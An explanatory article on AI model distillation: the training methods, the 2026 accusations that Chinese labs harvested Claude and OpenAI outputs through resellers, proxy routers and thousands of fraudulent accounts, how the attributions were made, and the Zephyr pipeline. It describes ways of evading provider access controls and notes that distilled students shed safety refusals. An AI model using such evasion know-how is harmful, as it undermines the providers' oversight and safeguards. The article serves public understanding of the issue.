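# Model distillation through unauthorised resellers and multi-stage synthetic-data pipelines: how it works and how AI labs try to detect and block it

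## What distillation is, and why providers restrict it

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used it for about a decade to transfer the abilities of a large model to a small one that costs less to run. The method requires only the teacher's outputs, so anyone who can send requests to another company's commercial model and keep the responses can use them to train their own.

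OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has complained publicly about unauthorised distillation of its models since early 2025. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, testified about the practice to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 (Toner, 2026). She noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had all published accounts of Chinese firms distilling their models.

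### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Suppose two models, a teacher and a student, must continue the sentence "The river was full of", and only three next words are possible. The teacher gives "fish" a probability of 0.6, "mud" 0.3 and "boats" 0.1. The student, not yet well trained, gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Distillation adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.

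*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), written at Google for image and speech recognition, gave distillation its name and standard recipe. The method builds on the fact that a trained classifier, the teacher, gives a probability to every wrong answer as well as the right one, and that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. For example, a classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of it being a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities, which the paper calls soft targets, includes this information, while the label "BMW" alone does not.

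A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities have more influence on training. The student trains at the same high temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single bias setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images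 of other digits.

A language model makes this kind of choice over and over. At each position in a text it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the method over to machine translation, with this loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

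Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $p$ is the student's. The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the student gets a target probability for every possible token at each position.

### Learning from text alone

A customer of a commercial model usually gets none of these probabilities. The provider runs the model on its own machines and sends back text. The soft target then shrinks, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, to a 1 for the token that actually appeared and a 0 for all the others, and the loss becomes

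$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. According to *SODA* (2026), SFT on the teacher's text is the dominant way of distilling proprietary models.

At temperature 1, each training step moves the student's score for a word in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the probability the student currently gives that word.

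| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push from the one word "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| mud | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| boats | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

With the full probabilities, the student learns to give "mud" somewhat more weight. With only the word "fish", it learns to give "mud" less weight, even though "mud" is a good continuation by the teacher's probabilities. This error averages out if the customer samples the teacher many times, because "mud" appears in about three responses out of ten and the average adjustment to each word is the same as with the full probabilities. A text-only student therefore mostly gets less information per response, and its developer can partly make up for that by collecting more responses. This works less well for very rare alternatives, which hardly ever appear in the text.

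The evidence suggests that the missing part matters less than one might expect. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, measured how a teacher model from the Qwen3 family spreads its probability over a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At 93.4% of positions, the top 15 tokens held at least 99% of the probability. Student models trained on those 15 alone did no worse on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, than those trained on the full vocabulary. The unlikely tokens seem dispensable, at least for this model family and this test. But 15 weighted alternatives still provide much more information than the single token a paying customer sees.

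In earlier work on machine translation, Kim and Rush trained student models on the teacher's chosen words alone, without its probabilities. The students saw one translation per sentence, the most probable one the search found. Although that translation carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability in the German–English experiments, these students beat students trained on word-by-word probabilities when translating English into German, and roughly matched them on Thai and English.

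More recently, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, distilled OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat into an open model with 14 billion parameters, using only the text GPT-5-Chat produced. Going beyond SFT, they trained a second network to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when the network mistook its responses for the teacher's. The student scored close to the teacher on a set of chat prompts graded by another OpenAI model, but this test provides little evidence about hard coding or long reasoning.

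Text also has the drawback of mixing the teacher's decisions with its writing style, so a small student has to learn both. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) found that students training to operate websites performed significantly worse when they imitated a style unlike their own. An advantage of text is that the teacher and student don't have to split it into the same tokens, as they do when the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities token by token.

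Developers can also use the teacher's text for preference optimisation, further training in which a model learns to favour the better of two or more answers. The teacher can write the competing answers or judge which is better.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many current models write out their working at length, in a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A student model that trains only on the answer, 408, gets no information about how it was calculated, and could reduce its loss by memorising it. A trace that multiplies 17 by 20, then 17 by 4, and adds the results gives the student a training signal at every step and a procedure that also works for 17 × 25.

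Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) measured the difference in *Compress-Distill*. They had a large Qwen model solve questions in mathematics, science, medicine and common sense, kept about 283,000 traces that ended in the right answer, and trained students on various versions of them. The figures below are for a 9-billion-parameter student trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

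| What the student trained on | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full traces and answers | 0.862 |
| Traces shortened by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.830 |
| Traces shortened more heavily by a 14-billion-parameter model | 0.815 |
| Answers only | 0.781 |

Full traces outperformed shortened ones for every student tested. When Griot and colleagues retrained all of the student's weights, answer-only accuracy fell to 0.550, but that student had mostly lost the ability to stop writing, so the LoRA comparison is fairer.

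The extra training data in traces cannot fully explain why they help. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned from complete traces finished 41.5% of its tasks on test websites, compared with 33.6% for a student that learned without them. Shortened traces gave worse results than no traces, with 31.0% of tasks finished when each trace was cut off after 500 characters and 26.8% when it was cut off after 250. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports gains of about 12 to 17 percentage points from traces on its main measures of how well models answer, or decline to answer, from conflicting documents, although some of its other measures moved by only a few points.

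Developers usually train reasoning models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for success. Traces can also let a developer who wants to catch up skip this step. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that smaller models can reach competitive performance through SFT alone when they learn from a stronger model's good traces. However, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many pairings of teacher and student and found that the strongest teachers often did not produce the best students. Traces from DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, frequently did little for a student with 3 billion parameters, and unfamiliar reasoning patterns from a different model family also often led to worse results.

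When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons, along with user experience and the wish to monitor the raw reasoning for misbehaviour. Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes as a safeguard that makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model.

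"Less useful" seems about right. In *Compress-Distill*, shortened traces still taught the student more than bare answers did, but the models that produced them were instructed to preserve the essential logical steps. A provider can write summaries that leave those steps out.

### What makes distillation authorised

The technique is the same whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it. Large AI companies routinely distil their own models. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash series, fast and cheap models that Google distils from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which Toner describes as largely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial competitor.

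Providers prohibit distillation when it is used to build a competing model. In the recent cases, according to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that the users meant to train rival models and had therefore breached the terms of service. Such a breach violates a contract, but it does not necessarily break the law.

As a second restriction, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. A Chinese lab that uses Claude therefore breaks the access rules before it trains anything, and has to go through someone else's account or a reseller.

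Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that copy a model's capabilities into another model without authorisation. A start-up that openly trained a rival chatbot on a few thousand responses from its own paid account could breach the provider's terms without meeting this definition.

### The reasons providers give

Providers also have a commercial reason to restrict distillation, because it lets competitors skip much of the work of developing a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that rivals can acquire powerful capabilities this way "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. The experiments above make it plausible that distillation saves time and money, but nobody outside the companies involved can check how much. Toner is more cautious, arguing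 that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale because it supplies only one input, mainly training data, and the developer still has to do everything else. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up with American ones.

The other reason is safety. Anthropic argues that US companies build protections against the use of their models for bioweapons or cyberattacks, that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep those protections, and that the danger grows if the developer releases the student for anyone to download. The loss of protections follows fairly directly from how the training works. A student that learns from text imitates refusals only if the training data contains them, and a developer collecting solutions to coding problems has no reason to include many. Screening software and account bans are separate from the teacher model,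 so the student can't learn them from its text. The student's developer can still add safeguards afterwards, so the risk also depends on what that developer chooses to do.

In September Anthropic went further, saying its own research had found that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributed this to general reasoning ability carrying over from one field to another. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so the finding deserves independent replication. It is plausible, since the digit network that had never seen a 3 also learned something its training data left out. But that network learned from the teacher's full probabilities, while a laboratory that collects Claude's responses has only the text.

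## The accusations of February 2026: OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's first three cases

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 competed with expensive American products, anyone could download it, and US share prices fell sharply after its release. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on training R1 and about $6 million on the base model it was built on, while rival models probably cost tens of millions. By the end of that January, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had taken some of R1's ability from OpenAI's models.

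OpenAI and Anthropic made broader accusations in February 2026, eleven days apart. The earlier dispute is a useful place to start because DeepSeek responded to it alongside a peer-reviewed paper, so outsiders can examine material from both sides.

### The dispute over R1

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025) provided the early details, citing anonymous sources. It reported that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The Decoder reported that Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation.

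The dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1's base model in December 2024 and R1 a month later. But Microsoft's researchers believed only that there might be a link, and a large transfer of data does not show what the recipient did with it. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, went further and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not describe the evidence.

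In April 2025 a US House committee that investigates competition with China concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to imitate American models. Leading US AI companies had told the committee they had "high confidence" in this, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its guardrails to extract reasoning outputs and had used its models to grade responses, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal (2025).

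The committee added that some of R1's reasoning structures and phrases matched the behaviour of OpenAI's models, in a passage quoted by Calcalist. Similar phrasing is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT output, and any model trained on the web will pick up some of ChatGPT's habits. Similar reasoning would be harder to explain that way, since OpenAI never published the raw reasoning traces of its o1 model, but this also means that nobody outside OpenAI can check the committee's comparison. Two companies' models may also come to reason similarly if both were rewarded for solving the same kinds of problems.

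DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said R1 had learned mainly through reinforcement learning and developed its own strategies, such as checking its work, without imitating examples that people had selected.

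In supplementary material quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the researchers conceded that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI models. They wrote that they had trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, and they denied deliberately adding OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the final stage of that training.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI examples. But he added that other laboratories had tried to replicate DeepSeek's recipe, and their results suggested it was probably good enough without them. Those results are good evidence that DeepSeek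 could have built R1 without OpenAI's outputs, but they can't establish that it did.

DeepSeek also did not fully explain how it acquired the data it used to turn the base model into R1, according to Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI companies on their openness. Before the main round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long reasoning examples. It says it explored several ways of getting them, including prompting models for detailed answers, tidying up the outputs of an earlier version of R1, and having human annotators refine the results. Stanford CRFM credits the company with clarifying how some models, such as DeepSeek's own V3, contributed synthetic data. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, the fine-tuning examples are a likely place for them, and outsiders cannot inspect those examples.

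As reported, the denial covers copying examples from other companies' models, including OpenAI's, but not the claim that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading. The denial also concerns the original R1, which DeepSeek updated in mid-2025. Some developers claimed that the updated model had learned from Google's Gemini models, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

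The public evidence indicates only that accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek took a lot of data from OpenAI shortly before R1 came out, and DeepSeek denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning. Some people in Washington still treated the matter as settled. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1.

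### OpenAI's letter to Congress

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the same House committee, the Select Committee on Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. Its main charge, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters, was disguised access. OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its restrictions, including access through "obfuscated third-party routers".

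A router in this sense is an online service that forwards a customer's request to a model, often choosing among several providers. The provider then sees the router's account and network address instead of the customer's. Many businesses use routers to reach several models through one connection, so using one is no sign of wrongdoing. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek's employees used them to hide where the requests came from.

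OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation in "programmatic ways", meaning with automated requests. Every company that builds a product on an API automates its requests, so the important part of the claim is the purpose. OpenAI can tell from its logs that software sent the requests, but not directly who wrote the software or what happened to the responses. It must have inferred those from other evidence, such as account details or the content of the requests, but neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported what that evidence was.

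OpenAI's other claims were about Chinese companies generally. In passages printed in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said Chinese companies used networks of unauthorised resellers to evade its controls. It also said that over the past year Chinese actors had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to using multi-stage pipelines, which generate synthetic data, clean it on a large scale and then apply preference optimisation. FDD presents the reliance on resellers as an accusation against DeepSeek in particular, but the passage Computer Weekly quotes does not name a company.

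The claim about pipelines would be the most significant for defenders if it is right, but it is also the hardest for OpenAI to confirm. A provider can reasonably guess that a customer is running a pipeline from requests to invent thousands of practice problems, rewrite messy answers or choose the better of two responses. But the cleaning and training mostly happen on the customer's machines, where OpenAI can't see them. OpenAI's account of a shift from one method to another is therefore partly observed and partly inferred, and its wording doesn't separate the two.

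In the letter, OpenAI reported activity by Chinese companies and university laboratories, and acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Bloomberg's account, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), adds that OpenAI had linked the activity largely to China and occasionally to Russia. In Bloomberg's paraphrase, OpenAI based its finding about DeepSeek employees' accounts on an internal review that "suggests" they tried to get around its guardrails, which sounds less certain than the wording Reuters quoted.

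Neither news agency's report gives the number of accounts or exchanges, a range of dates or an example of a request. OpenAI's claims therefore rest on its own staff's account of what they saw. They deserve some weight because OpenAI holds the logs and was making the claims to a congressional committee, but OpenAI is also a competitor. Access logs could not establish its charge that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research and was using the outputs to train R1's successor.

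DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

Google also published a complaint on the same day. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to replicate Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google blamed private companies "all over the world" and researchers, but named none of them. The complaint makes it more credible that large-scale collection was happening, but it does not support the case against DeepSeek.

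### Anthropic's three cases

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of generating a combined total of over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 "fraudulent" accounts. OpenAI's accusations had not included such figures. Since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, it said the companies had used proxy services that resell access.

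| Company | Exchanges | Approximate share | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading; rewritten versions of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Agentic coding; use and coordination of tools |

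Most of this activity concerned agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files, running programs and reacting to the results. Anthropic considers such work one of Claude's main advantages over competing models.

DeepSeek's requests differed in that some asked Claude to set out, step by step, the reasoning behind an already completed answer. Claude's reply is a reconstruction that may not match how it actually reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from the steps.

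In other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the student model to produce answers that Claude would score highly. The student may never be trained on any text that Claude wrote. These requests match what OpenAI had told Congress about grading in 2025, although the two companies were describing different teacher models.

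DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was "likely" using these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The requests show what DeepSeek wanted Claude to write, but they are only indirect evidence of how it used the text.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which Anthropic says made the operation harder to recognise as a single campaign. Moonshot later became more selective and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

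MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest, and Anthropic found it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say whether it had already discovered the campaign by then.

The quick switch suggests that MiniMax's system for sending requests did not depend on one teacher model, so it could send the same prompts to a better model as soon as one appeared. The switch is weaker evidence of distillation, because software companies that use Claude also have good reasons to move to a new version on the day it comes out. It is stronger evidence when combined with the other pattern Anthropic describes, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts sent near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

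The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. An engineer who uses Claude for coding every day could easily exceed that. Usage varied widely, and Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, but the low average helps explain why a provider that checks accounts one at a time could miss a campaign of this size.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

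Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a specific laboratory "with high confidence". Its accusation requires evidence that the accounts worked together, that a particular company was behind them, and that this company used the responses for training. Most of Anthropic's signals each support mainly one of these three claims.

The evidence of coordination is probably the easiest to accept. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic saw identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts. Unrelated customers would rarely share all of these. But a reseller that spreads its customers' requests over a pool of accounts would look much the same, because it pays for all the accounts and decides which one handles each request. Coordination can therefore show that one operator controls a group of accounts, but not who is buying from that operator.

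To get from the accounts to a company, Anthropic used several kinds of evidence.

**IP addresses.** An IP address identifies a connection to the internet. Requests to Claude from a laboratory's own office network would be strong evidence of the laboratory's involvement. Requests from a large cloud company's address would be much weaker evidence, because thousands of customers may share the same facilities. Requests through a reseller would be weaker still, because the provider normally sees the reseller's address, not its customer's. Anthropic mentions "IP address correlation" but does not say what kind of addresses it matched.

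**Request metadata** is the information that accompanies a request apart from the prompt itself, and it can include details of the account and the software that sent it. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. This could be the strongest evidence in the post, because matches to several people at one company would be difficult to explain as coincidence. But Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge it, such as whether the matches were on common usernames, which would count for little, or on verified work email addresses, which would be close to conclusive.

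Even a secure match to an individual doesn't show that the company directed the work. The 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would be implausibly many for a private project. A few DeepSeek researchers could more easily have produced 150,000 on their own initiative, although the tasks they chose look useful to an AI developer.

Anthropic lists "infrastructure indicators" without defining them. The term usually refers to things like servers, domain names and software configurations that recur in an operation. They are most useful for identifying a company that has its own distinctive set-up. If the company rents everything from a reseller, they may identify only the reseller.

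Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product plans and found that they matched. This is weak evidence on its own, because many AI companies were releasing coding and agent models at around the same time. It is more useful as a check on an attribution that already rests on other evidence, since a large mismatch would have counted against that attribution.

In some cases, Anthropic's partner companies had observed "the same actors and behaviors" on their own platforms. An independent observation would be valuable because a flaw in Anthropic's logs couldn't explain it. Anthropic does not name the partners or specify which cases they supported. It also shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and a partner that used those indicators to search for suspicious accounts would provide less independent confirmation.

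Having several signals helps only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a certain laboratory is behind a group of accounts, and then finds two signals, each of them ten times as likely to appear if the laboratory is responsible. If the signals are independent, the investigator multiplies the odds by ten twice:

$$\frac{1}{20} \times 10 \times 10 = 5$$

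The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour. But if both signals come from the same rented server, the second adds almost no evidence, and the odds stay near 1 to 2. Anthropic's combination of metadata, product timing and partners' reports looks reasonably varied, which makes its confidence plausible, but nobody else can work out the odds without the underlying data.

Attribution also affects the totals. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. To count a laboratory's exchanges in such a network, Anthropic had to separate them from everyone else's, presumably by content and structure. Its totals are therefore estimates that depend on an unpublished sorting method. They could be too high if they include ordinary requests, or too low if Anthropic missed part of a campaign.

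Anthropic cannot see what the laboratories did with the responses, so its claim that they used them for training is an inference. It bases this on the volume and repetition of the requests and on how closely they match the data that developers need for training. The inference is strong for MiniMax and Moonshot, because it is hard to think of another use for millions of repetitive exchanges about agentic coding, but it is weaker for DeepSeek.

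### Is DeepSeek's share too small to matter?

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. AI developers send large numbers of requests to competing models just to compare them with their own. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has around 14,000 questions, so running Claude through a dozen tests of that size would produce about as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. The grading could also be innocent, since researchers routinely use commercial models as judges when they evaluate their own.

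The nature of the requests supports Anthropic's interpretation better than their number does. A company that only wanted to evaluate Claude would have little reason to ask for written-out reasoning for completed answers or censorship-safe versions of political questions, and it would not need to spread the work over synchronised accounts.

A modest amount of data can also make a difference at the right stage of training. DeepSeek prepared R1 for reinforcement learning with only thousands of long reasoning examples, and *Compress-Distill* used about 283,000 traces in its experiments. 150,000 good exchanges would be enough to teach a model something specific.

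The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic found could not replace the rest of a model's training. The base model of R1 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to documentation that Stanford CRFM cites. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of that amount. This comparison does not measure how much Claude contributed, because fine-tuning tokens and basic training tokens do not have equal effects. But it makes it hard to believe that DeepSeek got most of its general ability from these exchanges.

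Anthropic nevertheless argues that recent advances by the three laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but its post contains no measurement of this. Estimating the benefit would require training the same model with and without the Claude data and comparing the results, which only the accused companies can do. The claim may be right for MiniMax, given its 13 million exchanges focused on coding and tools, but the published figures for DeepSeek don't support it.

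### Unpublished logs and missing replies

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post summarises the evidence with rounded totals, descriptions of the requests and one approximate example of a prompt, but includes no logs, account records or matched metadata.

Anthropic has legitimate reasons to withhold the data. The logs of a mixed proxy network would include requests from people unconnected to the three laboratories, and details of the matching would show future distillers which mistakes to avoid. Anthropic says it has shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. These recipients can check some of the work, but most are competitors of the accused laboratories, business partners of Anthropic or part of the US government. An independent auditor could examine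 the logs confidentially and publish a verdict on the attribution, which would largely meet the need for independent verification without exposing customers or methods.

The public record contains little from the accused companies. Computer Weekly's article on all three of Anthropic's cases includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. DeepSeek's 2025 statement concerned only how it had trained R1 and came months before Anthropic's post, so it does not address the cases. A company may stay silent because it has no good answer or because its lawyers advise it to, so the lack of a reply should not count as an admission. A simple denial would not settle much either. The accused companies could make a stronger case by letting an auditor inspect their training data, though this would reveal at least as much about their business as Anthropic's logs would reveal about Anthropic's.

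Anthropic's post alleges that the laboratories broke its terms of service and regional access restrictions, and cites no law. Fortune (2026) overstated the charge when it wrote that Anthropic had accused them of violating corporate law.

### The charge of hypocrisy

As soon as OpenAI complained about DeepSeek, critics pointed out that AI companies had built their own models partly by copying other people's work without permission. In January 2025, 404 Media ran the headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". Gizmodo made a similar complaint when the House committee released its findings that April.

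After the February accusations, Computer Weekly set out the copyright claims against Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers were suing it for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. In earlier filings, Anthropic had argued that training on copyrighted works was fair use because it was "transformative" and did not prevent sales of the originals. It had also argued that no company could license enough material to train a model like Claude "at any price". Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed materially from their own, but none replied before publication.

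A defender of the American companies could reply that anyone who opens a Claude account agrees to terms that forbid using it to build a competing model, whereas someone who writes a web page usually has no contract with the company that copies it. The defender could also argue that distillation of the kind Anthropic describes is meant to produce a direct substitute for the original, and that this purpose would make the distillation harder to justify under Anthropic's own reasoning about fair use.

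The argument about contracts is the better of the two, but it does not excuse the pirated books, which Anthropic had no right to possess. The argument about substitutes will not persuade a translator or illustrator who has lost work to an AI model. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore a strong objection to the companies' moral complaint, especially when they or their supporters call distillation theft. It is irrelevant to whether the accounts existed or who controlled them.

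### Policy aims and repeated claims

Both companies also wanted something from the US government. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. It reasoned that if Chinese laboratories progress partly by copying American models, their success does not prove that the restrictions have failed. It added that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips.

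The first half of that argument is sound if distillation explains much of the progress, but Anthropic has not measured how much it explains. The claim about chips needs qualifying. Collecting responses takes the laboratory very little computing power, because Anthropic's machines generate them. The laboratory needs advanced chips when it trains a model on them. Distillation can also reduce the amount of training a model needs, so it may make the chip restrictions less effective, as Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the post.

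OpenAI's interests are similar. In proposals to the White House in March 2025, it described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 and asked for a fair-use approach to training data, which it said would help protect America's lead, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Bloomberg's article on the 2026 letter also noted a commercial motive. DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription, which threatens companies that have spent billions on infrastructure and charge for their best models.

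These interests give the companies a reason to publicise distillation and describe it in the most alarming way, but they are weak evidence that the companies made up their claims. Anthropic named companies, gave figures, and told other laboratories and the authorities what to look for, so people checking their own records could have exposed a fabrication. Exaggeration is a more realistic concern, particularly about how much the accused companies gained.

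Repetition has also made the accusations look better supported than they are. The House committee's 2025 report cited OpenAI's testimony, and Mahmood's 2026 testimony cited the AI companies' accusations. An article in Just Security said it is "now clear" that China's efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, citing the February disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. These citations all trace back to the same few companies' logs, so they are not separate confirmations.

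Anthropic's findings lend some independent support to OpenAI's, since the two companies compete and each examined its own platform. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Bloomberg, noted that in early April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing should help them find coordinated accounts sooner, but if two of them later accuse the same laboratory, both may be relying on the same tip.

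## A published pipeline, step by step

OpenAI named the stages of a pipeline in its letter, but the passages quoted in the press don't explain how they work. Open-source researchers have built pipelines with the same stages and released their data and scores, so outsiders can see what each stage does and whether it helps. These projects don't show what DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax did with Claude's responses, but they give a good idea of what a competent team could do with such responses.

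### Zephyr, a complete example from 2023

In *Zephyr* (2023), Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues turned Mistral 7B, a freely available base model with 7 billion parameters, into a chatbot without paying anyone to write or rate answers. They used two existing datasets that other researchers had made with the help of OpenAI's models.

The first, UltraChat, contained 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model can produce data like this with very little human input. The developer gives the teacher a seed prompt, asks it to write a new prompt based on its answer, and repeats the process.

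Tunstall and colleagues first trained on all of it. The resulting chatbot got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation, filtered out unhelpful responses, and used the remaining conversations for SFT. About 200,000 were left, less than 14% of the original set.

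The second dataset, UltraFeedback, had 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models. GPT-4 had scored every answer on qualities such as honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instructions. For each prompt, the team used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to tell apart.

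Finally, they trained the chatbot on these pairs with preference optimisation. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

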